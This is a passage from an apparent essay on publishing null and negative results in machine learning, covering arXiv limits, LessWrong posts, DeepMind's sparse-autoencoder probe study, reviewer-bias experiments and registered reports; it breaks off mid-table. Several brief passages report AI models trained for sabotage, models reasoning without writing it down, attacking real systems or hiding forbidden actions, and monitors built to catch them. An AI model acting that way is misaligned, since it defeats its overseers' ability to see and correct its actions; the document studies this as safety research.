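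Since 2024 arXiv has allowed each author only three active submissions at a time. On 1 October 2026 it added a limit of two submissions a month, and rejected papers count. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the monthly limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Submissions had doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and had generated almost 9,000 support requests. They still rose to 42,000 in October, the first month of the monthly limit, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

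Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit makes the amount of science on record depend on how much time volunteers have, when researchers with AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days. Still, few people will have more than two papers a month, so the limit itself should keep few null results from being posted.

The attitude behind the announcement may matter more. 闻乐 (2026), who covered it for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that arXiv also complained about "thin" papers, which are narrow and have little content, and "salami" papers, which split one study into several. A two-page account of a failed idea, like the tiny papers at ICBINB, could look thin to a moderator. A null result posted separately from the successful part of the same project could look like salami. Reporting both in one paper avoids this and is also better for readers.

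### LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

LessWrong is a discussion site that hosts a great deal of AI safety research. Anyone can create an account and post, but moderators review new users' first contributions. The Alignment Forum is a smaller sister site for technical work, where only members can post directly. Its posts also appear on LessWrong, with a separate score on each site. For example, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, posted by a Google DeepMind team in December 2025, has 151 points on LessWrong and 62 on the Alignment Forum.

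Readers vote and comment on posts after publication, which takes the place of review. Votes from users with more points count for more. Users can also vote separately on whether they agree with a comment, so a comment can score well for being useful even if many readers think it is wrong. Moderators promote some posts to a "curated" list, and once a year users reassess posts from the year before.

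These formats can work well even for a result only a few paragraphs long. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, made a negative claim about sparse autoencoders, which are tools for splitting a model's internal activity into readable features. When researchers replace the activity in one layer of a language model with an autoencoder's version of it, the model predicts text less well. Bushnaq estimated that it usually becomes no better than a model trained with a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He thought few outsiders knew this, because most papers reported the damage on a scale that made it look small.

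The comment scored 90 points, and two experts on the subject replied. Leo Gao agreed that computing power was a good metric, but added that researchers should also measure how well they can explain the features. Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, thought the claim was probably true but warned that converting the damage into computing power is difficult. His criticism was fair, since Bushnaq had extrapolated from a general formula. A referee might well have raised the same points, but probably months later and in private.

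LessWrong's moderators also restrict AI-written text. A policy they announced in March 2025 requires authors who use a language model to put substantial work of their own into the text and to leave out claims they haven't checked. Some authors try to prevent suspicion that a model wrote their posts. *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy*, a November 2026 post by tsogt, links near the top to a report from Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text.

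This policy especially affects abandoned projects. The easiest way to write one up is to give a language model the notes and logs and ask for a report, and someone who has lost interest in the project is unlikely to check the report carefully.

### What the laboratories publish

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside language models, publishes short *Circuits Updates* on its own site, including minor points it is unlikely ever to write a paper about. In the introduction to the October 2026 issue, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) ask readers to treat the contents like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Small results are not necessarily negative, however. The only item in that issue is an improved tool for reading the concepts a model represents in its intermediate layers. Anthropic's alignment researchers have a separate blog for research notes. Its recent posts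 cover two tools for testing models and a report that the company's audits can catch a model trained to commit obvious sabotage.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team took the idea from Anthropic but was more explicit about failures. In its first progress update, on the Alignment Forum, it said it would share work that did not yet meet its bar for a paper, including replications and negative results. OpenAI's alignment team has had a blog for informal updates since late 2025.

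Only a laboratory's employees and their collaborators can publish on its blog, and they may need the company's approval first. But their posts reach readers who already follow the laboratory's work.

### Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

The best-known negative result in this informal literature is in the DeepMind team's second progress update, from March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wrote at the start that they did not consider the work a good fit for a paper.

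At any given layer, a language model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers, or vector, x. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild x from a large dictionary of directions d₁, …, d_M:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M.

Here b is a constant vector, and the strengths f₁, …, f_M, called latents, are never negative. Training penalizes both errors in the rebuilt vector and nonzero latents, so the network learns to describe any piece of text with only a few latents. Researchers hoped that each latent would stand for one concept, such as a language or an emotion.

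Nobody has a list of the concepts a model uses, so it is hard to tell how well an autoencoder has found them. DeepMind's team therefore chose a task with practical value, detecting whether a user's prompt has a harmful purpose. If autoencoders were as useful as their supporters hoped, they should at least come close to simpler methods on some task of this kind.

The simpler method was a linear probe, which combines all the numbers in x into one score. The team compared it with probes that could use only one or a few latents. They expected the linear probe to do better on familiar data because it trains directly on labelled examples. But they thought a probe with a few meaningful latents would do better on new kinds of prompts because it would rely less on accidental features of the training data.

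They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, using activity from layer 20 of Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, text added to trick a model into complying. Some of the harmless prompts looked harmful, such as those asking how many words a nasty request contained. They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that had not appeared in training. The scores are AUC values, so 1 is perfect.

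| Probe | Familiar kinds of prompts | New kinds of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, on the original activity | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One latent | much worse, even on the training data | worse |
| About 20 latents | nearly perfect | distinctly worse |
| Linear, on the rebuilt activity | about 0.002 lower | 0.04 to 0.05 lower |

The result was the opposite of what the team had predicted. The probe in the last row could use everything in the rebuilt vector, so its lower score can't be due to a poor choice of latents. The autoencoder had lost some information that mattered for new kinds of prompts.

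### Was the test fair?

Smith and colleagues worried that their autoencoders were at a disadvantage because the training data had not included the model's replies in conversations. Further training on such replies closed about half the gap between the single-latent probe and the linear probe, but no variation they tried closed all of it.

The team also found a flaw in their data. The harmless training prompts included questions, whereas the harmful ones were all instructions, so a probe could score well just by detecting question marks. They noticed this because one of the best latents seemed to respond to question marks, and they removed this and similar differences before the final comparison. Finding the flaw was the main success for autoencoders in the study, but it also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have relied on the same shortcuts. The team pointed this out and added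 that other researchers had found similar flaws with simpler methods.

Another limitation is that the linear probe scored 0.999, so no other method could do noticeably better. The test showed that autoencoders did worse than a simple method, but it could not have shown that they did better. A harder task would have been more informative. The study also covered only one concept in one model.

The team also did not establish why the autoencoders did worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the autoencoders may have learned the right concepts poorly or missed some of them. They may also have represented misleading patterns just as clearly as useful ones. Smith and colleagues guessed that several of these explanations were true. A reviewer for the Negative Results category at NeurIPS could reasonably have asked for experiments to decide between them, which might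 have taken months, but the team could publish on a forum without running them.

The rest of the post is rougher. It includes a new training penalty for latents that are active too often, which the team had not tested on any practical task. It also contains two "TODO" notes where the team meant to add references. When a reader questioned the penalty, one author replied that they would probably have checked it further if they were continuing the work, but "thought it better to release it than not".

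Outlets that accept rough or unfinished write-ups are valuable because they remove some of the work that stops people from reporting null results. In the social science experiments that Franco and colleagues traced, researchers never wrote up most of their null results. The danger is that readers will give an untested idea the same weight as a careful experiment published next to it.

### The decision and the replies

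The team announced that it would give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and study other subjects, such as how further training changes a model internally. It said its own experiment alone would not have justified this. Several other groups, including one that had tried using autoencoders to detect deception, had found at about the same time that they did poorly on practical tasks, and there were few clear successes. Smith and colleagues thought the field had probably invested too much in autoencoders, but they did not call them useless.

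The replies were a mixture of serious criticism and noise. One reader made a good objection that a referee might have missed, arguing that the test was unfair because the researchers had started from a human concept. The model might represent harmful intent slightly differently, and an autoencoder that correctly found the model's version would still do worse than a probe trained on human labels. The reader suggested testing instead whether autoencoders can predict the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse a request.

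Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, agreed that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate account of how a model works should lower their expectations. He had never expected that much and thought rough descriptions could still be useful. In his own work, autoencoders had helped stop a classifier from relying on gender without any examples labelled by gender. But he acknowledged that a simpler technique, deleting certain words, had performed well on the same task, which made him less confident.

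Another commenter criticised the new penalty, then admitted skipping the paragraph that addressed the criticism. Someone else used the discussion to promote an unrelated project. Authors do not have to answer comments, even good ones, whereas at a journal they must usually satisfy the editor before publication.

A moderator added *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* to LessWrong's curated list, praising it for reporting negative results and explaining how much they had changed the team's plans. The post also appeared in an audio feed for curated and popular posts.

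It is unclear how many later papers cite the post. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) give a "growing number of negative results" as the reason for their study, but those results came from several papers. They tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew, and the autoencoders found only 9% of those features. This supports the DeepMind team's suspicion that autoencoders miss concepts, though results on artificial data may not carry over to real models.

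The Google DeepMind team stood by the decision in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It wrote that it had spent much of 2024 improving measures that were weak evidence of usefulness, and that it would have struggled to reach a confident conclusion without practical tasks. It still considered autoencoders good for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. The post advises researchers to limit open-ended exploration to about two weeks and to move on if they can't find a task to check their ideas against. Researchers who follow this advice will abandon many small projects, most of which may justify only a few paragraphs in a progress update.

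Other researchers drew different conclusions about autoencoders. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, call them a valuable tool and present a new version. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the company Goodfire, argues that researchers can understand most individual neurons directly and may not need to untangle networks first. DeepMind's post contributed to this debate but did not settle it, and a single negative result generally shouldn't.

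### Similar findings from junior researchers

A few weeks earlier, the junior researchers Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels and their colleagues had reached much the same conclusion more formally in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They compared autoencoder probes with simpler ones under difficult conditions, such as incorrect labels or very little data, and found that the autoencoder probes did not consistently do better. The paper appeared at ICML, and Smith and colleagues discuss it repeatedly in their post.

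The pair also wrote a forum post about the work, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, in which they describe how promising results for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once they had looked hard for a strong baseline. They had wanted autoencoders to win and found this discouraging, but they came to see that "a rigorous negative is still an important contribution". They note that their results had become "substantially more negative" since an earlier post on the subject a few months before. Publishing quickly can therefore mislead readers about positive results too, since anyone who read only the first post would have come away with too favourable an impression.

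This example shows that junior researchers can get attention for a negative result, but these two had help that an unknown researcher could not count on. They did the research under Neel Nanda in MATS, a mentoring programme. Nanda and another member of DeepMind's team co-authored the paper and helped write the DeepMind post.

A commenter under DeepMind's post described a comparison of simple methods that he and others had made at MATS in 2023. They found that linear probes classify well but rely mostly on accidental patterns, and that researchers cannot use the directions the probes find to change a model's behaviour. Subtracting the average activity for one class of examples from the average for the other worked better. The group posted these results on LessWrong but formally published them only as one figure in a much larger paper. The commenter wrote that, in hindsight, the results "should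 probably have received more attention".

The commenter is hardly neutral, and the two results differ in timing as well as in their authors' standing. In 2023 sparse autoencoders were just becoming popular, so fewer people had reason to care how well simple methods worked. By March 2025 many researchers had spent a year or more on autoencoders, and a leading team was telling them that this had probably been too much. That would have been news whoever had done the experiment. But much of the post's interest came from its announcement that DeepMind was changing its priorities, which a student could not have made.

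### A change of direction at Anthropic

More recently, on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how neural networks work. The team now puts more effort into research that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Most of the reasons concern new needs. Researchers can often catch a model misbehaving by reading its written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at this than earlier Claude models. The team also has to investigate cases where models attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions, which often depends on finding out what the model was "thinking".

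Another reason, closer to a negative result, is that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, according to Lindsey. Translating internal activity into ordinary text has worked better, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on this approach, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

This is useful for a student deciding what to work on, because it shows where a well-funded team expects progress. But it is weaker evidence than DeepMind's post, in which Smith and colleagues reported an experiment that others could criticise and repeat. Lindsey's remark about difficulty is a judgement on years of work, and it is persuasive mostly because of who made it. An outsider cannot easily tell whether the original aim is impossible, slow to achieve, or just less urgent than it used to be.

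### Standing, attention and finding the work later

There is some reason to rely on the author's standing. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, a forum post from another MATS participant, points out that a failed attempt provides almost no evidence unless readers believe that whoever made it was competent. Readers give a well-known team the benefit of the doubt, but an unknown author has to earn it with details such as code, the settings tried and a baseline that performs as well as other people have reported.

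The people who most need a quick, informal outlet may have to do the most work to be believed there. The hypothetical team with the multi-layer deception probe could post its null result in an afternoon. If nobody on the team was well known, readers would want the same checks as a TMLR reviewer, and would probably move on if those were missing. A rejected author at least receives reviews, while someone whose post gets no comments cannot tell whether readers found it wrong, boring or too long, or never saw it.

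Forum posts are also harder to find and cite than papers. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* has eight authors, but the citation data in its page code list only Lewis Smith. The text of the sparse autoencoder post lists Smith first, while the audio feed lists Nanda first, so a database could easily record them as two different works. A preprint on arXiv has a permanent identifier and a fixed list of authors, and academic search engines cover it well. Researchers who can get an arXiv endorsement can post a preprint there and a short summary on a forum, as Kantamneni and Engels did.

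One forum post considers a central database that would accept experimental plans in advance and guarantee publication whatever the result. This would make failures easier to find, and AI systems might one day search the database for patterns across thousands of small experiments. But the few people able to check whether the work was competent might have better uses for their time, and researchers would have to write for a venue that their colleagues might not respect. The post concludes that the idea is probably not worth pursuing, and suggests that well-known researchers could instead encourage others to publish their failures.

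## How reviewers judge null results, and review that hides the outcome

Several experiments, none of them in machine learning, have tested whether reviewers think less of a study because of its outcome. Researchers write versions of a study that differ only in the results, then randomly assign each reviewer one of them. Most of these experiments found that reviewers prefer positive results, but the size of the preference varied widely, and it may not keep many papers out of journals.

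### Results that reviewers dislike

For *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) sent a manuscript to 75 reviewers for a behaviourist psychology journal and got 67 reviews back. The manuscript described an invented experiment on whether rewarding young children for doing puzzles makes them less interested in puzzles once the rewards stop. Critics of behaviourism thought rewards had this effect, and behaviourists almost uniformly denied it.

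The results agreed with the behaviourists in one version and contradicted them in another. Two versions had mixed results, with discussions that favoured opposite sides. The last left out the results, and Mahoney told its reviewers that the editor would evaluate them separately. Reviewers gave ratings from 0 to 6. For the recommendation, 0 meant rejection and 6 meant acceptance without changes.

| Results in the manuscript | Reviews | Rating of methods | Recommendation | Noticed an error |
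|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with reviewers | 12 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Contradicted reviewers | 14 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71% |
| Mixed, discussion agreed | 13 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 54% |
| Mixed, discussion disagreed | 14 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 29% |
| None | 14 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 36% |

The methods were the same in every version, but reviewers rated them much higher when they liked the result. A test across all five groups found no significant difference in these ratings, so part of the gap may be chance. Mahoney had made the error by accident, giving a total of eight children, which could not be divided into the study's equal groups. Three of 12 reviewers noticed it when they liked the results, compared with 10 of 14 when they did not. The pattern reversed with mixed results, so the evidence that reviewers' preferences affect whether they notice errors is rather weak.

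In Mahoney's experiment, the version that contradicted reviewers reported a clear effect that they did not believe in, not a null result, though the experiment is often cited as evidence of bias against such results. Reviewers liked the mixed versions least, and these were closer to null, but the data in them were deliberately ambiguous, and a reviewer can reasonably reject an inconclusive result.

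In *Publication Bias in Academic Decision-Making in Clinical Psychology*, Schiekiera and colleagues (2025) asked 303 researchers to judge 16 invented abstracts. The researchers thought abstracts without a significant result were less likely to be submitted, read or cited, but they showed no such bias against results that contradicted the study's hypothesis.

Mahoney's kind of bias probably matters most for negative results about existing methods, since some reviewers will have built their own work on those methods. The failure of a stranger's new idea is more likely to bore reviewers than to annoy them, because they have no stake in it.

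### A null result in surgery

Science News' *Journal bias* describes an experiment in which Emerson, Leopold and colleagues (2010) directly tested how reviewers judge a null result. They invented a trial of whether giving patients antibiotics for another 24 hours after joint or spine surgery prevents infections. Surgeons disagreed about this, so either answer would have been useful to them. The researchers wrote two versions of the manuscript, one in which one treatment did better and one in which there was no clear difference.

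The team sent the manuscript to 238 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals, and 210 returned reviews. The reviewers had agreed to take part and knew a test manuscript might arrive during the year, but not which manuscript it would be. Of those who read the positive version, 97.3% recommended publication, compared with 80.0% of those who read the null version. Reviewers also scored the methods section higher in the positive version (8.24 against 7.53), although it was identical in both. The team had planted five errors in both versions, and reviewers found an average of 0.41 in the positive one and 0.85 in the null one.

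The preference was much stronger at one journal than at the other. At the *Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, 98% of reviewers recommended the positive version and 71% recommended the null version. At *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*, the figures were 97% and 90%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Four out of five reviewers still wanted to publish the null result. It came from a well-designed trial of a question that readers cared about, and few abandoned machine learning projects meet that standard. But the journal's reviewers liked nearly everything, so a slightly lower opinion of a paper was less likely to lead to rejection there. NeurIPS rejects three quarters of its submissions, so a small drop in scores could easily get a paper rejected.

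### The null result penalty among economists

For *The Null Result Penalty* (2022), Chopra, Haaland and colleagues surveyed 480 economists from 200 leading institutions. Each economist read four short descriptions of studies and estimated the chance that a named journal would publish each study. The team randomly chose whether each description reported a sizeable effect or one close to zero, but kept the sample size and the standard error (a measure of how precise an estimate is) the same.

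One study gave $8,000 to students from low-income homes. In the positive version the money raised the share who finished a degree by 6.6 percentage points, and in the null version by 1.1 points. The standard error was 2.9 points in both.

The economists thought a null result lowered a study's chance of publication by 14.1 percentage points, or about a quarter. They also rated null studies 0.37 standard deviations lower in quality and 0.33 lower in importance, and expected their colleagues to rate them even lower. Journal editors applied about the same penalty as PhD students, so inexperience doesn't explain the penalty.

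In a second survey, 95 PhD students and early-career economists judged how precise each estimate was. They rated the null results 1.27 standard deviations less precise than the significant ones, even when they could see the standard error. Chopra and colleagues think this mistake accounts for part of the penalty.

Another part may be reasonable. In the example about students, the 95% confidence interval for the null version runs from about −4.6 to 6.8 points, which includes the entire effect reported in the positive version. The positive version shows that the money probably helped, while the null version is closer to inconclusive because it is compatible with both a useless programme and a very good one. The experiment therefore doesn't show how economists would treat a null result precise enough to exclude any effect worth having.

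Chopra and colleagues also told some of the economists what experts had predicted. When the experts had expected a large effect, the economists put a null result's chance of publication a further 6.3 points lower, the opposite of what we would expect if reviewers valued surprise. This is awkward for the Negative Results category at NeurIPS, which requires results to be surprising. Reviewers may take a surprising failure as a sign that something went wrong with the test.

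The penalty was also 3.7 points larger when the description gave a p-value instead of a standard error, though this difference could be due to chance. Giving a p-value had a clearer effect on ratings of quality. Researchers with null results probably do better to report how large a gain they can rule out than to write that a difference was "not significant".

Only 3.4% of the economists the team invited completed the main survey. Those who did were guessing what a journal would do without reviewing a full paper, and their answers had no real consequences.

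### A smaller effect at a conference

A test at a psychology conference came somewhat closer to how machine learning works. *Metascience on Peer Review* (2020), by the organisers Malte Elson, Markus Huff and Sonja Utz, describes how they slipped an invented abstract in among the real submissions in 2015. According to Neuroskeptic, in *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?*, 127 reviewers rated it, and the version with a significant result scored about 1 point higher on a 10-point scale than the version without one. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.039), and the organisers doubted that it would noticeably change acceptance rates.

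The abstracts were at most 300 words, so reviewers had little to judge apart from the result. This could have exaggerated their preference for positive results. But the organisers were known for supporting open science, and their reviewers may have been unusually fair to null results.

Records of what journals accept are more reassuring. The Association for Psychological Science's *Are Psychological Scientists Overvaluing Significance?* cites four studies, mostly of medical journals, as evidence that editors accept papers without significant results as often as papers with them. One of the four covered the *Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, whose reviewers had strongly preferred the positive result in the antibiotics experiment.

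Both findings can be true. Authors tend to submit only their better null results, and these may be accepted as often as ordinary positive ones despite some bias. Editors may also overrule reviewers. The experiments with invented manuscripts measure bias more cleanly, but the acceptance records are more useful to an author who wants to know the chances of acceptance.

### Would machine learning reviewers do the same?

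The preference for positive results appeared in psychology, surgery and economics, so machine learning reviewers probably share it. The tables in most machine learning papers also show at a glance whether a method beat the others, and reviewers can easily use that in place of their own judgement.

But comparing reviews of manuscripts that differ only in their results is a less convincing test of bias in machine learning. Bugs in new code usually hide gains, so a sensible reviewer should trust an experiment a little less when its result is null. Chopra and colleagues looked for this sort of reasoning among economists and found little sign of it. If null results made people doubt a study's quality, the doubt should have been greater for studies by PhD students or from less prestigious universities, about which people know less. In machine learning the suspicion has a better basis, so an experiment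 would need to include a version of the manuscript with convincing checks for bugs to separate reasonable doubt from prejudice.

Some evidence comes from computing itself, but it is mostly about what gets published. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2013), co-written by the statistician Anne-Laure Boulesteix, includes a survey of 43 papers that introduced new methods. None reached a negative conclusion, so the true share of such papers that do is probably below 7%. The survey can't show whether reviewers rejected papers with negative conclusions or researchers never wrote them.

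In a 2015 pilot study, Boulesteix and colleagues collected information about unpublished projects in computational research. They reported mainly on the difficulties of doing so and proposed a formal definition of publication bias for the field. Computing has no register of planned studies to check publications against, as medicine does for trials.

Another way to study reviewers is to compare the scores of papers that report null results with those of similar papers that report gains. The data are available on OpenReview, where some conferences, including ICLR, publish the reviews of both rejected and accepted papers. No one seems to have published such a comparison. It would need about 115 papers of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a penalty of 0.37 standard deviations, the effect on quality ratings among economists. It would be hard to find enough null papers and to match them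 with positive papers of equal quality.

### What NLP reviewers are told

Organisers of NLP conferences have long believed that their reviewers care too much about record results. In ACL's *Reviewing Advice*, the 2021 organisers complained that some reviewers at earlier conferences had given low scores to any system that did not match the state of the art. They told reviewers not to reject papers for that reason, or accept them only because their numbers were better.

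Most of the reviewing now goes through ACL Rolling Review, a system that several NLP conferences share. Its guidelines list common criticisms that are often poor reasons to reject a paper, including "The results are negative". The explanation is that if something consistently fails where people could expect it to work, "the community does need to know about it". Another criticism on the list is that the results don't beat the latest record, which reviewers should ignore if the authors never claimed a record.

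Two other entries help authors who report null results. Reviewers should not complain that a finding is unsurprising, because something can seem obvious in hindsight even if nobody had tested it. This is nearly the opposite of the NeurIPS rule for negative results. Reviewers should also not demand extra experiments unless the paper's claim depends on them. An author who claims only that a method failed on two models can therefore resist a request to test four more.

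The guidelines include a small element of results-blind review. Reviewers should first skim the paper for its question and method without looking at the results, so that hindsight doesn't make the answer seem obvious, but nobody can check whether they do this.

Authors can report a review that breaks the guidelines, and the area chair will take the report into account, which gives the advice some force. It is unknown whether the advice has changed the scores of papers with negative results.

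ACL had tried a more formal approach, with a separate review form for its category of negative results. The *Review form for LONG NEGATIVE RESULT research papers* (2010) reminded reviewers, when judging whether a paper suited the conference, that ACL wanted to broaden its range of research. The category did not last long enough to show whether the form helped.

### How much of a decision is chance

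Chance, as well as bias, affects which papers are rejected. In 2014 NeurIPS had two independent committees review the same 166 papers, and they disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them (26%). More than half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, and again about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if the review had been repeated.

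If two committees each accepted 23% of papers at random, they would disagree on about 35% of all submissions. The real committees disagreed only somewhat less often. In the 2021 data, a paper that one committee rejected had about a 15% chance of being accepted unchanged by the other.

Reviewers seem unaware of how much they disagree. Mahoney asked his reviewers to predict how closely their recommendations would match, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They predicted 0.72, but the actual figure was 0.30. Their agreement on the quality of the methods was only 0.03. Some of the disagreement arose because reviewers had read different versions of the manuscript, but the methods were the same in every version.

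A single rejection is therefore weak evidence about a null result, or about prejudice against null results in general. Authors who suspect that they were rejected because their result was null may be right, but they cannot know. Suppose reviewers at NeurIPS applied the penalty that the economists expected and cut the chance of acceptance by a quarter. The acceptance rate would drop from 24.5% to about 18.4%. Detecting that drop from decisions alone, with the usual 80% power, would require about 700 null papers and 700 comparable positive ones.

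The 2021 experiment also suggested that greater selectivity would make decisions more arbitrary. The Negative Results category has a high bar, so its outcomes may be especially hard to predict.

Many good papers get published after a rejection because their authors believe in them and submit them elsewhere. Researchers who have already abandoned a project are more likely to stop after one rejection. Random review decisions may therefore keep more null results than positive ones out of the literature, even if reviewers treat both alike.

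### Deciding before the results are known

The surest way to stop reviewers from judging a study by its outcome is to have them decide before they see the outcome. Mahoney's reviewers who saw no results gave the manuscript a recommendation of 3.4, slightly above the 3.2 it received when it included results that reviewers liked.

Psychology journals have used this approach since 2013, in a format called the registered report. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, recommend it for machine learning, and Gencoglu and colleagues had proposed much the same in 2019. It has four steps:

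1. The authors submit a hypothesis, the reasons for it and a plan of the experiments.
2. Reviewers assess the question and the plan, and suggest improvements.
3. If they approve, the journal accepts the paper in principle, and only then do the authors run the experiments.
4. The journal publishes the paper whatever the results, provided the authors followed the plan.

The hypothetical team with the multi-layer deception probe would explain in its proposal why the extra layers should help and which models it would test. It would set the same tuning budget for the new probe and the baseline, and specify enough test answers to detect a small gain. It would also state in advance what result would count as a failure.

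Reviewers might reply that two models are too few, or that the team should first plant an artificial signal across several layers to show that its code can find one. The team could still add that check at this stage. At an ordinary conference, the team would hear the same criticism only after the experiment was over and its members had moved on.

The promise of publication also makes researchers much less tempted to search for a flattering analysis. Bell and Kampman cite a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 67% admitted to selective reporting and 54% to presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as if it had come first.

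Karl and colleagues suggest a form of review for machine learning that hides the outcome at first, even if the experiments are already finished. Authors would submit a shortened paper without the results, and reviewers would make a first decision based on the idea and the experimental design. They would then read the full paper and check its soundness before the final decision.

This is faster, and it could accommodate a project that has already failed. But reviewers get a second chance to reject the paper once they know the outcome, and a reviewer who dislikes null results can usually find something unsound. It also comes too late for anyone to improve the experiment, and it doesn't stop authors who see a null result from deciding not to submit.

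### What happens when journals try it

Null results are far more common in registered reports than in standard papers. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 152 standard psychology papers with 71 registered reports. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the standard papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

The gap can't all be due to publication bias. Many of the registered reports were replications, and researchers may choose to replicate findings they already doubt. Authors may also pick this format for risky ideas, since it protects them if the ideas fail. But for a success rate of 96%, psychologists would have to be almost always right and have excellent tests, which is not believable.

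Political scientists have tried this approach too, in a special issue of *Comparative Political Studies* whose reviewers and editors saw no results until they had decided what to publish. The editors, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Results Free Review* (2016), found the submissions good and the reviews thoughtful. However, reviewers still wanted significant results. They found it hard to accept that a null finding might mean a theory was wrong, rather than that the study had low power or poor measures.

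Hiding the outcome does not stop reviewers from worrying about a weak test. The same worry makes machine learning reviewers suspect bugs and bad settings. The advantage of results-blind review is that reviewers have to raise this concern while the authors can still address it.

Political scientists who obtained a null result after this kind of review wrote on the blog Good Authority that, as junior faculty, they were relieved their time and money would still lead to a publication. They also thought the reviewers had considerably improved their experiment, partly by pushing them to consider beforehand what a null result would mean.

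Registered reports are still a minority choice, even in psychology. Jennifer Tackett, the editor of *Clinical Psychological Science*, told the Association for Psychological Science that clinical psychologists have been slow to adopt them and that she finds it hard to see why.

### The pre-registration workshops at NeurIPS

Two NeurIPS workshops on pre-registration, in 2020 and 2021, tried the idea in machine learning. Authors submitted proposals with a motivation, a method and an experimental protocol but no results. Reviewers chose among these, and authors presented the accepted proposals at the workshop in December. They then ran the experiments and wrote full papers, which appeared in the *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research*.

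The workshops showed that researchers in the field can work this way, at least on a small scale. It is unclear how many of the papers reported null results, or how many accepted proposals never became papers. The second number matters because authors who have been promised publication can still lose interest and not finish when their experiment fails, especially when the reward is a workshop paper.

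NeurIPS does not seem to have hosted a third pre-registration workshop. Karl and colleagues attribute the lack of interest in pre-registration partly to how fast the field moves and the flexibility researchers need to keep up.

A shortage of reviewers is another obstacle, and Gencoglu and colleagues conceded in 2019 that it would prevent the field from reviewing all papers this way. Reviewers have to assess each accepted project twice, and they also have to review proposals for projects that would otherwise have failed without being submitted. The shortage has since worsened. ACL Rolling Review (2026) received about 17,000 submissions in May 2026 and calls its situation a reviewing crisis.

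### Can exploratory work follow a plan?

Machine learning researchers seldom begin with a fixed hypothesis. They try something, look at the results and change the method, often several times a day, so a plan written in advance would be out of date within a day. Bell and Kampman acknowledge that even psychologists disagree about whether pre-registration suits computational research. For example, nobody can predict the best settings for a new method, because researchers have to find them by exploring.

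They suggest that authors commit in advance to a search procedure instead of to specific settings. Authors would state which settings they will consider and which algorithm will choose among them. They could also explore freely beforehand, as long as they keep those preliminary experiments separate from the final test. This would improve on ordinary practice even without review.

Reviewing a study's plan before the experiment is run answers the objection for the final test of an idea, but not for the weeks before that test, when most ideas are abandoned. Even at a venue as quick as ICBINB, the deception-probe team would have waited longer for permission to start than it spent on the whole project. Few people would accept that wait for an experiment they could run the same afternoon.

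Researchers could also secretly run the experiment before submitting the plan for it. That is difficult for a psychologist who has to recruit several hundred people, but many machine learning researchers can get their answer overnight and then submit proposals only for the ideas that worked. Reviewers couldn't tell, and the published record would look more trustworthy than it was.

Both problems shrink when experiments are expensive. Nobody casually repeats a training run that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a few months of review are worthwhile if they reveal a badly tuned baseline before the money is spent. Bell and Kampman make a similar point about early feedback and the rising cost of computing. Large comparisons of existing methods are also good candidates for registered reports, because the methods are known beforehand and the main question is whether the comparison is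 fair. The optimizer comparison by Bolatov and colleagues could have been a registered report without much change.

An abandoned project usually can't be preregistered, because its results are already known. The register of planned safety experiments that a MATS participant considered on a forum would usually exclude it for the same reason. The two-phase review that Karl and colleagues describe could still consider such a project, but no major machine learning conference seems to offer it.

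## What employers and funders make of null results

Researchers deciding whether to write up a failure also have to consider how it will affect their chances of getting a job or a grant. One large survey has asked scientists about this, but it covers every field. The evidence on AI safety is more limited. It consists of selection criteria and calls for proposals, which seldom mention null results, and press reports about companies that restrict what their researchers publish.

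### A survey of 11,069 researchers

Springer Nature, one of the largest scientific publishers, ran the survey from November 2024 to January 2025. It reported the answers in several parts, including *Challenges in publishing null results in a journal* and *The benefits of sharing null results*. The final sample had 11,069 people from 166 countries, all of whom had published in a peer-reviewed journal and expected to do so again.

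| | Researchers | Share of those with null results |
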